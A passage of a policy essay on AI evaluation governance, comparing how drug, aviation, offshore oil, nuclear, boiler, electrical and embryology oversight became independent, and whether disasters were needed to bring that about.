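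In a smaller comparison, the researchers let the evaluator sell developers extra attempts at a test and early access to new tests. Extra attempts inflate scores through luck alone. The best of ten tries at a noisy test will, on average, be about one and a half standard deviations above the true score. In two runs with language models, the average gap grew by 0.011 and 0.008. This fits the worry about evaluators that depend on developers' fees, but two runs are very few, and the effect on market concentration went in opposite directions in these runs and in the 30 that used fixed rules.

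The simulation offers little help in choosing between routes to independence. It has no insurers or purchasing rules, and Dave and colleagues outlined an experiment on audits but did not run it. In their example run, the regulator audits the leading developer five rounds after a critical incident. This is weak evidence that checks need a crisis, because the simulated regulator sees only public signals such as scores, news coverage and incident reports, not a model's true abilities, and so has little reason to act in quiet times. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

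### Whether evaluation breeds complacency

Some people who are very worried about AI think early evaluation on weak terms is worse than none. The bluntest version of this argument is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The author argues that evaluations are useful only if the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, and knows of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to do anything. The author also argues that evaluators take money and talent that could go into campaigning for such a law.

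The post's author also objects to where evaluation places the burden of proof. Experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the author thinks developers should have to show that their work is safe. Evaluators instead let development continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. The public may then take their silence as reassurance, even though Britain's AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

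*The AI Eval Political Economy*, which Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 model was new, raises a related worry from a more sympathetic position. Each time evaluators publish an alarming result and the company releases the model anyway, people get used to ignoring alarming results. If no harm follows, opponents of regulation can later say the evaluators were wrong last time. Leicht thinks that using evaluations more under these conditions "might make things worse".

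In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader argued that a law restricting AI companies needs somebody to enforce it, and that legislators will find it easier to pass one if capable evaluators already exist. Another pointed out that the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas already regulate AI, and said that evaluators had often helped bring such laws about. This reader added that under common-law systems the public has to make the case for regulation anyway, so evaluators did not shift the burden of proof.

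These laws make it hard to argue that evaluation has blocked regulation. But neither side has evidence on whether stronger laws would have passed if the people working on evaluation had lobbied instead. Both sides have something to gain, since the post recommends ControlAI to donors as an alternative to evaluators.

The second reader also compared AI with American drug regulation, arguing that the Food and Drug Administration gained its full powers in 1962 because of both public outcry over a disaster and the groundwork laid by earlier laws. This comparison supports the claim that evaluators' early work prepares for a crisis, but it gives no reason to think that such work can make the crisis unnecessary.

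To counter complacency, Leicht proposes connecting evaluation results to decisions. The evaluator or someone else would turn each set of findings into a clear recommendation, from no release to release without limits. They would also specify whether the concern was about the current model or about where the technology was heading. A developer could still ignore the recommendation, but outsiders would know.

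## Drugs, aviation, oil and nuclear power: independence after disaster

American drug law is the favourite example of reform after an outcry, and writers on AI often treat it as typical. The histories of drugs, aviation, offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power only partly support the claim by Brundage and colleagues that, for other technologies, rigorous outside oversight in many cases "began only after major disasters". In all four fields, a public body was already responsible for safety before the disaster, but it lacked either the power to do the job or enough distance from people who wanted the industry to grow. Somebody in each field had also already proposed some kind of remedy.

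These industries are useful for working out what a disaster adds to a reform that people are already trying to pass. They can't show that independence requires a disaster, because they are famous for having had them.

### Drugs

In 1937 the FDA could act against a medicine with a false label, but no law required a company to test a new drug for safety before selling it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, and the company sent out 633 shipments.

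More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the medicine. With help from local officials, they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, so fewer than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The FDA's only legal basis for the seizures was that the product was mislabelled. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

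In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill to replace the old law, calls the five-year struggle over it "a campaign of attrition". But he also reports that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The bill's supporters were fighting to keep Congress from passing a law that lacked the provisions they thought essential. This supports the view that a weaker law would probably have passed without the deaths.

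Dangerous medicines had been on sale throughout those five years, but had not been enough to get the bill passed. After the poisonings, the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, listed several: dinitrophenol, which had killed and blinded people, cinchophen, which damaged the liver, and preparations containing thyroid or radium. The FDA had even assembled an exhibition of harmful and worthless legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". The elixir differed in the ways one would expect from Birkland's work on focusing events. The deaths came within weeks of one another and from a single product, and newspapers and radio stations were warning the public while inspectors were still hunting for bottles.

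President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required a safety review for new drugs, but a company could start selling its drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days, even if the only reason was that the reviewer was overworked.

Frances Kelsey became one of those reviewers in 1960. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and refused to approve the drug. Javorsky writes that the American licensee visited her dozens of times to press its case, and that some of her colleagues also criticized her. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies.

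So a check that Congress had created after an earlier disaster spared the United States most of the harm from thalidomide. But while the application was pending, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients in what counted as clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of these later reported babies with deformities. Kelsey could stop the company from selling thalidomide, but the law gave the FDA much less control over what happened before a drug went on sale.

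A bill was already pending this time too. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but by the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum. Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July, and President Kennedy signed the drug amendments on 10 October. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits the "near disaster" at home with helping to pass the bill. According to another FDA history, 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress produced a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster.

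The thalidomide case partly answers the worry that evaluators who prevent every disaster will never gain stronger powers. Kelsey prevented most of the harm in the United States, but the FDA's powers still grew because other countries had approved the drug and Americans could see the harm it caused there. An AI evaluator is less likely to have such a clear comparison, since developers often release a model in many countries at about the same time.

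Together, the two laws changed a great deal on the six tests of independence. A company can't choose its reviewer, or dismiss the FDA and keep selling. Since 1962, a new drug has needed the agency's approval, so the agency's failure to object is no longer enough, and the manufacturer has had to prove that the drug works as well as that it is safe. The FDA also gained regular factory inspections. The result on payment is more mixed. Drug companies now pay fees that help fund the reviews, and U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85* (2007), which renewed them, dedicates the money to speeding up drug development and the review of applications. A company can't withhold its fee to punish a strict reviewer, but the agency now relies partly on money that Congress raised to speed up the process.

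Companies still run their own trials. In Stein and colleagues' terms for the parts of an audit, the manufacturer collects most of the evidence and the FDA judges it, so the independence lies in the review. A reviewer can demand better evidence but can't easily see what a badly designed or dishonest trial has missed. The FDA later took steps to address this, and from the late 1960s Kelsey led a division that oversaw the investigators who ran trials. An AI developer that tests its own model and shows an outsider the results has much the same arrangement on paper, except that Kelsey could keep the product off the market.

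### Aviation

By 1956, American airlines already answered to federal officials. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran civil air traffic control, and a separate Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents. No airline had hired either agency, but the agencies could not keep up with the growth in flying. The Grand Canyon Historical Society reports that air traffic doubled between 1950 and 1955, with 65 mid-air collisions in those years. The control system couldn't keep aircraft flying on instruments apart from those flying by sight.

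On 30 June 1956 a Trans World Airlines plane and a United plane collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying under visual flight rules, which made the pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other.

Reform had started before the crash. A chronology by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) lists House hearings on the government's role in aviation just before its entry for the collision. The hearings covered problems in air traffic control, the arrival of commercial jets and the way the executive branch organised aviation. Before the collision, President Eisenhower had also appointed Edward Curtis to plan improvements, in 1955 according to the Historical Society or in February 1956 according to *Air Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*. In May 1957 Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency, to be in place by 1959.

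Two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, occurred within a month of each other in the spring of 1958. On 13 June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, Eisenhower asked Congress for swift action. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, ten weeks after his request and almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

*Air Law* says it took several tragedies to awaken Congress. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* more carefully calls the 1956 collision "a major factor" in the agency's creation, which fits the dates better. Curtis wanted a new agency by 1959, and the country got one at about that time. The crashes may well have kept the reform on schedule, since Congress could easily have failed to act on the Curtis report. But the idea didn't come from the crashes, and the government was already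 looking at the problem before the first one.

The 1958 Act also did less for independence than these histories suggest. Its main purpose was to bring civil and military air traffic under one authority. It separated the new agency from the Commerce Department, but airlines had not chosen or paid the old agency either, so little changed in those respects. The new agency was also without a parent department only until 1967, when it became part of the new Department of Transportation. Stein and colleagues found that aviation today has heavy public involvement at every stage of an audit, although the FAA has also delegated a good deal of certification to manufacturers, with results that became notorious after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

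### Separating the crash investigator from the regulator

Accident investigation is a better example of structural independence, and it is also the case in which a disaster is hardest to find.

The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated crashes until 1967, when Congress gave the work to a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* describes the board as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation. This independence was odd because the FAA was part of the same department, and a crash investigation can easily become an investigation of the FAA, whose controllers, rules or certificates may have contributed to the crash. Lush and Hinton point out in *National Transportation Safety Board* that the board's money and administrative support also came through the department. A finding that embarrassed the FAA would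 therefore also embarrass the department that handled the board's budget.

Congress ended the arrangement with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The board became fully independent on 1 April 1975, according to Counsel Stack, a legal reference site.

Accounts of why Congress acted emphasise the conflict of interest. According to *National Transportation Safety Board*, an encyclopedia entry, the board often ended up investigating the FAA, and Congress separated them to avoid conflicts between agencies. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* puts more weight on politics, describing the original board as a political organisation open to manipulation. Neither attributes the change to a particular crash. EBSCO also gives no example of manipulation, and the board could have been open to political pressure without anyone having applied it.

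In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. After a similar failure in 1972, the board had asked the FAA to require changes to the door, but the FAA had settled for voluntary fixes by the manufacturer. The crash would have been a powerful argument for independence, and someone in Congress probably noticed. Still, timing alone is poor evidence that the crash influenced Congress, especially since the industry had a serious accident most years.

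The conflict of interest was probably the main reason for the separation, and crashes seem to have mattered because they kept exposing it. How much actual interference contributed is uncertain. Unlike the 1938 drug law, this reform was not a response to a single crisis. But it isn't a clear example of reform without disasters either, because accident investigators do their work only after accidents happen.

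The board does well on most of the six tests. According to the NTSB, the President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The board's money no longer comes through the Department of Transportation, and the department can't close it down. The NTSB says its mandate includes evaluating how well government agencies protect safety. It publishes its accident reports and recommendations.

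It cannot make anyone follow those recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days, but may refuse. This is a weak duty to act, but much stronger than the one most AI developers face, since they can usually leave an evaluator's report unanswered.

Access also has a drawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* reports criticism that the board relies heavily on experts from transport companies with an interest in the outcome to help gather facts and analyse data. Some critics wanted the board to use government laboratories and universities instead. But the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for the company that built it, and the same is true of a new AI model.

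### Offshore oil

In offshore drilling, the conflict of interest was inside the government. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, policed safety on offshore rigs and also collected the government's income from leases and royalties. More drilling meant more revenue, so the agency had a reason to be lenient with the companies even though none of them had hired it. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the official inquiry's conclusion: "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling." The inquiry also found that the agency's funding stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically, according to a summary by the Arctic research consortium ARCUS.

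On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. In May President Obama announced an inquiry by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The commission concluded that the disaster was preventable and blamed identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean (Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). Its co-chairman Bob Graham also blamed the government, complaining that the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its own rules (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011).

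One reform was already in draft in 2009, when the Minerals Management Service proposed that offshore operators adopt formal safety management systems. In October 2010 its successor made a broader version compulsory. This safety rule would not have made anybody more independent. The final version required companies to have their systems audited but let them use their own qualified staff.

The change to the regulator came much faster. Within weeks of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be broken up, and by 18 June it had a new name, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. Salazar could move quickly because the reorganisation did not need an act of Congress, but a later secretary could also undo it without Congress.

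The speed of the reform made it somewhat less thorough. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports the co-chairmen's objection that all the new bureau's divisions still answered to the same senior official, who could trade safety against revenue. The commission wanted an independent safety agency within the department that paid enough to attract good engineers. According to the insurance news site ProgramBusiness, the agency's head would serve a fixed term, which would make it harder to dismiss someone for an unwelcome decision. In October 2011 the department created a separate Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, but it and the leasing bureau reported to the same assistant secretary.

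Deepwater Horizon led to a limited improvement on the six tests. Rig inspectors no longer worked in the same bureau as the officials who sold leases and collected royalties, but the inspectors did not get the protection against dismissal or the distance from the rest of the department that the inquiry had recommended.

### Nuclear power in Japan

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated Japan's reactors. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

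Parliament appointed its own inquiry that December, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which it described as the first independent commission it had chartered under Japan's constitutional government. The commission found that the regulator had in effect let the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), regulate itself. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* quotes the commission's evidence that officials would ask the operators what they intended to do before introducing a new rule. Scientific American reports that the commission also found that regulators and Tepco both knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines, but the regulators let the company decide when to act.

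This regulator was not independent, even though the industry neither appointed nor paid it. It formally had the access and legal powers that many AI evaluators would like, but it did not use them, partly because it belonged to a ministry that wanted the industry to succeed. Governments that set up AI testing bodies face a similar problem, since the British and American institutes both belong to departments responsible for promoting technology or commerce.

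In 2002, long before the accident, Tepco admitted to falsifying inspection records, and Eisaku Sato, then governor of Fukushima, called for the safety agency to be separated from the ministry. Tepco's leaders lost their jobs over the scandal, but the agency stayed in the ministry. The proposal succeeded only after the disaster. This is some of the best evidence in these histories that the severity of a crisis matters, although it comes from a single country and industry.

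Parliament passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June 2012, and the authority began work in September, 18 months after the accident. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. Operators had to show the authority that their reactors met new standards before restarting them. The new arrangement set firmer terms for selection and the duty to act, and ended control by the ministry that promoted nuclear power. However, most of the authority's first employees had worked for the old regulator.

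The law passed about two weeks before parliament's own commission reported. In the oil case too, Salazar had broken up the old agency months before the inquiry finished. Acting before the inquiries finished was probably defensible, because public attention fades and the conflict of interest was already obvious. But the most careful analysis of each regulator's failures arrived too late to shape the first reform. Japan also restarted a reactor at Ohi in July 2012, before the new authority existed, because of worries about the energy supply.

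The Fukushima inquiries also had trouble with independence. *Lessons From Fukushima*, an academic comparison of the four main investigations, found that the bodies that ran them each doubted the others. After a disaster, people distrust both the company and the government, so even an honest official inquiry may not convince them.

An independent regulator may still ask the wrong questions. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) distinguishes two approaches to safety. In "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks, the operator completes them, and a pass is supposed to mean that the plant is safe. In the alternative, which the commission associates with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the authority sets an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator works out how to achieve it. Moving a homework-style regulator to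 another ministry does not address hazards that its tasks leave out. A test of an AI model can also leave out hazards, even if every term of the contract makes the test independent.

### What the disasters added

Disasters seem to have led to the most reform where decision-makers already had a detailed proposal before them. The 1938 drug law passed eight months after the deaths and gave the FDA a strong new power. The 1962 amendments passed less than three months after the publicity over thalidomide, following years of work on the bill. The Interior Department moved even faster after Deepwater Horizon, but it had no detailed plan for an independent safety agency, and its reform was shallower. This fits Kingdon's view that the proposal has to exist before the window opens. Four industries are too few to prove it, and Japan fits less well because it created a fairly strong regulator without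 a bill ready to pass.

Public bodies already oversaw all four industries before the disasters, and the reforms gave them more power or moved them away from a department with other priorities. Many outside evaluators of AI are instead hired by the companies they evaluate, like accounting firms, whose clients kept paying them even after Enron. So these histories are fairly good evidence that a disaster can strengthen a public regulator, but weaker evidence that one would make private evaluators independent of the companies they evaluate.

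| Field | Who checked before | What happened | Reform already proposed | Main change on the six tests | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | FDA, with no power to require safety tests | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937; thalidomide, 1961–62 | Bills dating from 1933 and from Kefauver's hearings | Sale depends on an outside review; companies still run the trials | 8 months after the 1937 deaths; under 3 months after the 1962 publicity |
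| Aviation | Commerce Department; separate accident board | Grand Canyon collision, 1956; two more in 1958 | Curtis plan for a new agency by 1959 | Little in 1958; crash investigators left the regulator's department in 1975 | 26 months for the 1958 Act; 8 years to separate the NTSB, with no single trigger |
| Offshore oil | Minerals Management Service, which also collected revenue | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Safety management rule, 2009 | Safety split from leasing and revenue, but within one department | Under 2 months for the first reorganisation; 18 months for a separate safety bureau |
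| Nuclear power, Japan | Agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Fukushima, 2011 | Calls for separation after the 2002 scandal | New commissioners, approved by parliament, outside that ministry | 18 months |

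## Fields where independent checking came without a disaster

The strong claim is that structural independence never comes without a crisis. A convincing exception would be a reform that no disaster, scandal or near miss made possible. The reform must also have created a checker that the industry didn't control, because industries write rules and consult experts all the time. Most of the cases people cite fail one of these tests, and one of the most popular fails both.

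### The German boiler inspectors

TÜV, the popular example, was founded after a disaster. It is the model for a fund proposal in Tech Policy Press that calls for trusted institutions "before the first disaster forces our hand". On 28 January 1865, a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. An inspector could have found the crack in the boiler in time, according to *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history from Meile der Innovationen. Mannheim was in the Grand Duchy of Baden, which had no boiler inspections. Less than a year after the explosion, 22 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

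Even after a fatal explosion, few other boiler owners wanted to join the association. Membership grew only in 1868, when Baden's trade ministry urged all of them to join. The association could then afford its first full-time inspector, Carl Isambert, who found wedged safety valves, design faults and staff who did not know how to run their boilers. So the voluntary model needed government encouragement as well as a disaster.

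The association wasn't independent of the people it inspected either, since boiler owners had founded it and held its shares. Joint ownership made it hard for one angry owner to have Isambert dismissed, and the inspections seem to have worked. Isambert found far fewer faults on a second tour, and a year later he reported that no boiler the association had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. But owners also had another reason to like the arrangement, because companies in such associations could avoid government inspections after 1871, according to the German broadcaster DW.

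TÜV's later history is also a warning. After Germany opened the inspection market to competition in the 1990s, the TÜV organisations became large companies competing for contracts. DW reports that TÜV Rheinland approved a French company's breast implants that turned out to contain counterfeit silicone. When a patient complained about a hip replacement that TÜV Süd had certified, the company replied that its job had been to check the paperwork. Michael Adams, who researched the system at Hamburg University, wants the state to supervise the inspectors.

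Prussia might be a better example than Baden. It required approval for steam boilers from 1831, and its officials inspected them regularly from 1856. But boilers had been exploding across Europe for decades by then, so explosions probably influenced the Prussian rules. In Manchester, engineers and mill owners founded an inspection association in 1855 because boiler explosions were increasing in Britain. The businessmen of Mannheim therefore already had models available, which they copied after their own disaster.

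### The 1926 Air Commerce Act

American aviation is a stronger counterexample, because the industry asked for regulation. People with commercial interests in flying pushed the government to set safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's profile of the lawyer who did most to draft the Air Commerce Act. The FAA says elsewhere that industry leaders thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal action.

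They had good reason to think so. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, describes an airline industry with inadequate aircraft, almost no airports, no liability insurance and a sceptical public. A federal licence would reassure passengers, and the government would pay for beacons and other navigation aids. This was the reverse of the situation that worried Olson, because the small, concentrated group, the industry, wanted the law and nobody had to organise the passengers.

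Industry support alone was not enough, and several earlier bills had failed in Congress. Downs thinks some kind of federal regulation became inevitable in February 1925, when a new law handed airmail to private contractors and drew big investors into aviation. That September, the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm. General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge had Mitchell court-martialled and appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation policy.

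The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. It recommended that the government inspect aircraft and license pilots, and Coolidge signed a law along these lines in May 1926. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* attributes the hurry to Coolidge's fear that a House committee, which was about to report, would call for a single department to run both military and civil aviation.

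The law followed a fatal crash and a public scandal, although both concerned military aviation. They probably made the law come sooner, but I see little sign that it would have been impossible without them. Coolidge had told Morrow in March, months before the *Shenandoah* was lost, that he might want him to look into aeroplanes. The airmail contracts and the industry's lobbying also came before the crash and the scandal.

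The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* is a weaker example of independence than of early regulation. It gave the Secretary of Commerce power to rate aircraft, examine pilots and revoke their certificates, and airlines could not choose a friendlier regulator. But the Secretary also had a duty "to foster air commerce", the same conflict of interest that later caused trouble in offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power. The Secretary could also accept reports from the manufacturer's own staff when judging an aircraft's airworthiness.

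The Act was less successful at getting accident findings published. It required the Secretary to investigate the causes of civil air accidents and make them public, but Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, recounts that the department's Aeronautics Branch adopted a policy of keeping its findings secret. Journalists and politicians began to object in late 1928, but the branch reversed the policy only after Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, died in an airliner crash on 31 March 1931. Time magazine later blamed the secrecy on a law that forbade officials to publish findings about individual crashes, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 1926 Act. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, Congress had regulated aviation without waiting for an airline disaster, but the public could not read the accident findings until after one.

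### Underwriters Laboratories and the insurers

Fire insurers set up a private testing laboratory in the 1890s, largely to protect themselves. In 1892 they were considering refusing cover for the World's Columbian Exposition, a huge fair in Chicago, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the fair. Merrill had already urged his employer, an insurance association, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association had turned him down. After the fair, insurers and some electrical manufacturers helped him open a laboratory, which issued its first test report in March 1894. This account comes from Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history written with open pride in the company.

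Two fires could be cited in support of the strong claim, but neither came shortly before the insurers hired Merrill. The Great Chicago Fire of 1871, which UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes as "seared into" the insurers' minds, was more than 20 years old by then. The fire that killed 12 firemen in the fair's Cold Storage Building in the summer of 1893 began after they had hired him, and investigators blamed the deaths on a badly designed smokestack. According to *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire.

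The insurers did face a steady stream of claims, because fires were common in American cities and electricity was a new cause of them. This supports the earlier argument that insurers can want an accurate evaluator even when legislators aren't interested. The argument applies less well to AI, because fire insurers knew what fires cost, while AI insurers have few past losses on which to base a price.

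The laboratory was at first fairly independent of the manufacturers whose products it tested, because insurers provided most of its money. In 1917 it separated financially from the insurers' national board and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. Both sides had reasons to separate. The insurers feared lawsuits from angry manufacturers, and Merrill disliked press notices that made the laboratory sound dependent on the insurance industry.

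This was an auditee-pays model, but it had some protections. A manufacturer paid whether its product passed or failed, and about half passed. The laboratory refused to consult on products that had failed. Councils of outside experts, many from insurance companies, reviewed its findings. Inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the tested sample. Most importantly, the label was valuable because insurers relied on it, so granting it too freely would have hurt the laboratory's own business.

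The protections did not require the laboratory to publish its results or anyone to act on them. The laboratory sent favourable results to insurers, while a product that failed simply went without a label. It also could not make anyone buy the products it approved. In 1903, nine years after the laboratory opened, a fire killed 602 people at Chicago's Iroquois Theater, which its owners had advertised as fireproof but whose fire extinguishers were tubes of baking soda.

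Merrill's engineers could also clear a material of one danger and miss another. In their first official test, they found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof, though it absorbed water. The laboratory's later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, long before people understood how deadly it was to inhale.

Insurers have also supported independent testing of cars. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) describes how American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. The institute crash-tests cars and publishes ratings that influence both buyers and designers. Insurers fund it, so it is independent of carmakers. When manufacturers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the institute tested them and found that they cost more to repair than the previous year's cars.

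No single disaster led to the institute, but people had been dying on the roads in growing numbers for decades. Frazier, who wants a similar body for AI, acknowledges that crashes are immediate and easy to observe, while some harms from AI may take years to appear. Access also differs, since anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

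### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

The scientists who met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 acted before their technology had hurt anyone. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The about 140 people at the Asilomar meeting, most of them biologists, agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories used stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines.

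Asilomar is one of the best examples of people setting norms early. No disaster or scandal preceded it, and it is hard to identify even a near miss, because the scientists were worried mainly about experiments that nobody had yet done.

The resulting oversight was not structurally independent. NIH paid for the research and also wrote the rules for it. Scientists dominated its advisory committee in the early years, and committees that universities set up for themselves did much of the day-to-day checking. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, while private companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them. NIH then relaxed the guidelines as experiments went ahead without harm and scientists became less worried.

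The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers were a fairly small group who knew one another, few of them stood to lose money from a short delay, and NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Frontier developers have far more money at stake, and no outside funder has the same power over them.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civil nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to license. Congress abolished it in 1974. Another agency took over its research and development, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

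This made the regulator structurally more independent. The President nominates its five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and they serve fixed terms. The United States removed reactor safety from the agency that promoted nuclear power 37 years before Japan did the same after Fukushima. As in Japan, though, many of the new regulator's staff had worked for the old one.

Pressure for the split had built without a major accident. Critics accused the commission of neglecting safety to help the industry grow. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had failed to carry out a new environmental law properly. In 1972 the commission opened long public hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work, and some of the government's own experts voiced doubts. These episodes were embarrassing, but calling them scandals would mean applying the word to routine events at many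 government agencies.

Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission in place for years after two earlier reactor accidents. In 1961, an explosion at an experimental army reactor in Idaho killed three operators, and in 1966, some of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit.

The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 is a better objection. It made energy policy urgent, and many politicians wanted to reorganise the government to develop new energy sources faster, including nuclear power. President Nixon had proposed a split in June 1973, before the embargo, but the oil shortage probably helped it pass Congress. If so, a crisis did help the reform, though one unrelated to reactor safety. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that an industry must cause harm before it gets an independent regulator, but it is weaker evidence that such a reform can pass when politics is calm.

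### Britain's embryology authority

In 1978 a woman in Oldham gave birth to the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The birth was a medical success, but it raised questions that British law did not answer, such as how long scientists could keep a human embryo alive for research. The government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority set up by law and a 14-day limit on research using embryos. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the new authority began issuing licences in 1991.

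The authority does well on most of the six tests. A clinic commits a crime if it creates embryos without a licence, and the authority can inspect clinics and revoke their licences. Clinics pay licence fees, but they can't switch to another licensing body if they dislike the result. The law reserves the chair and at least half of the seats for people who are neither doctors nor researchers in the field. Ministers appoint the members, so the authority is more independent of the clinics than of the government.

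Britain began licensing embryo research after a fierce moral argument, without a disaster. In 1985 a bill to ban the research passed an early vote in the House of Commons by a large majority, then ran out of time. Researchers could see that Parliament might prohibit their work. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. Many scientists came to support a permanent one because regulation, though a burden, was better than a ban.

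The threat of a ban had some of the same effect that a disaster has elsewhere, because it gave the people under scrutiny a reason to stop resisting. But nobody had exposed misconduct or come close to causing an accident, so calling the controversy a crisis would mean counting strong public disagreement as one. Almost every important law would then follow a crisis, and the strong claim would again be true by definition.

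| Case | Was there a crisis beforehand? | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| German boilers, 1866 | Yes, a fatal explosion | An inspection association owned by boiler owners |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | No airline disaster, but a military crash and scandal | Rules and a public regulator that also promoted the industry |
| Underwriters Laboratories, 1894 | Frequent fires, but no single trigger | A private checker with insurers' backing, later living on manufacturers' fees |
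| Highway safety institute, 1959 | A rising death toll, but no single trigger | A checker independent of carmakers, with no power over them |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975–76 | No | Rules and expert committees |
| Atomic Energy Commission split, 1974 | No recent reactor disaster, but an oil crisis | A regulator separate from the agency promoting nuclear power |
| Embryology authority, 1990 | No, but a threatened ban | A licensing authority that clinics do not control |

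The embryology authority alone refutes the strong claim as a universal rule. The highway institute and the Atomic Energy Commission split add some support, subject to the reservations in the table. All three had a motive besides foresight. Insurers were losing money in the highway case, Washington wanted to reorganise energy policy in the atomic energy case, and scientists feared a ban in the embryology case.

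### What a list of cases can prove

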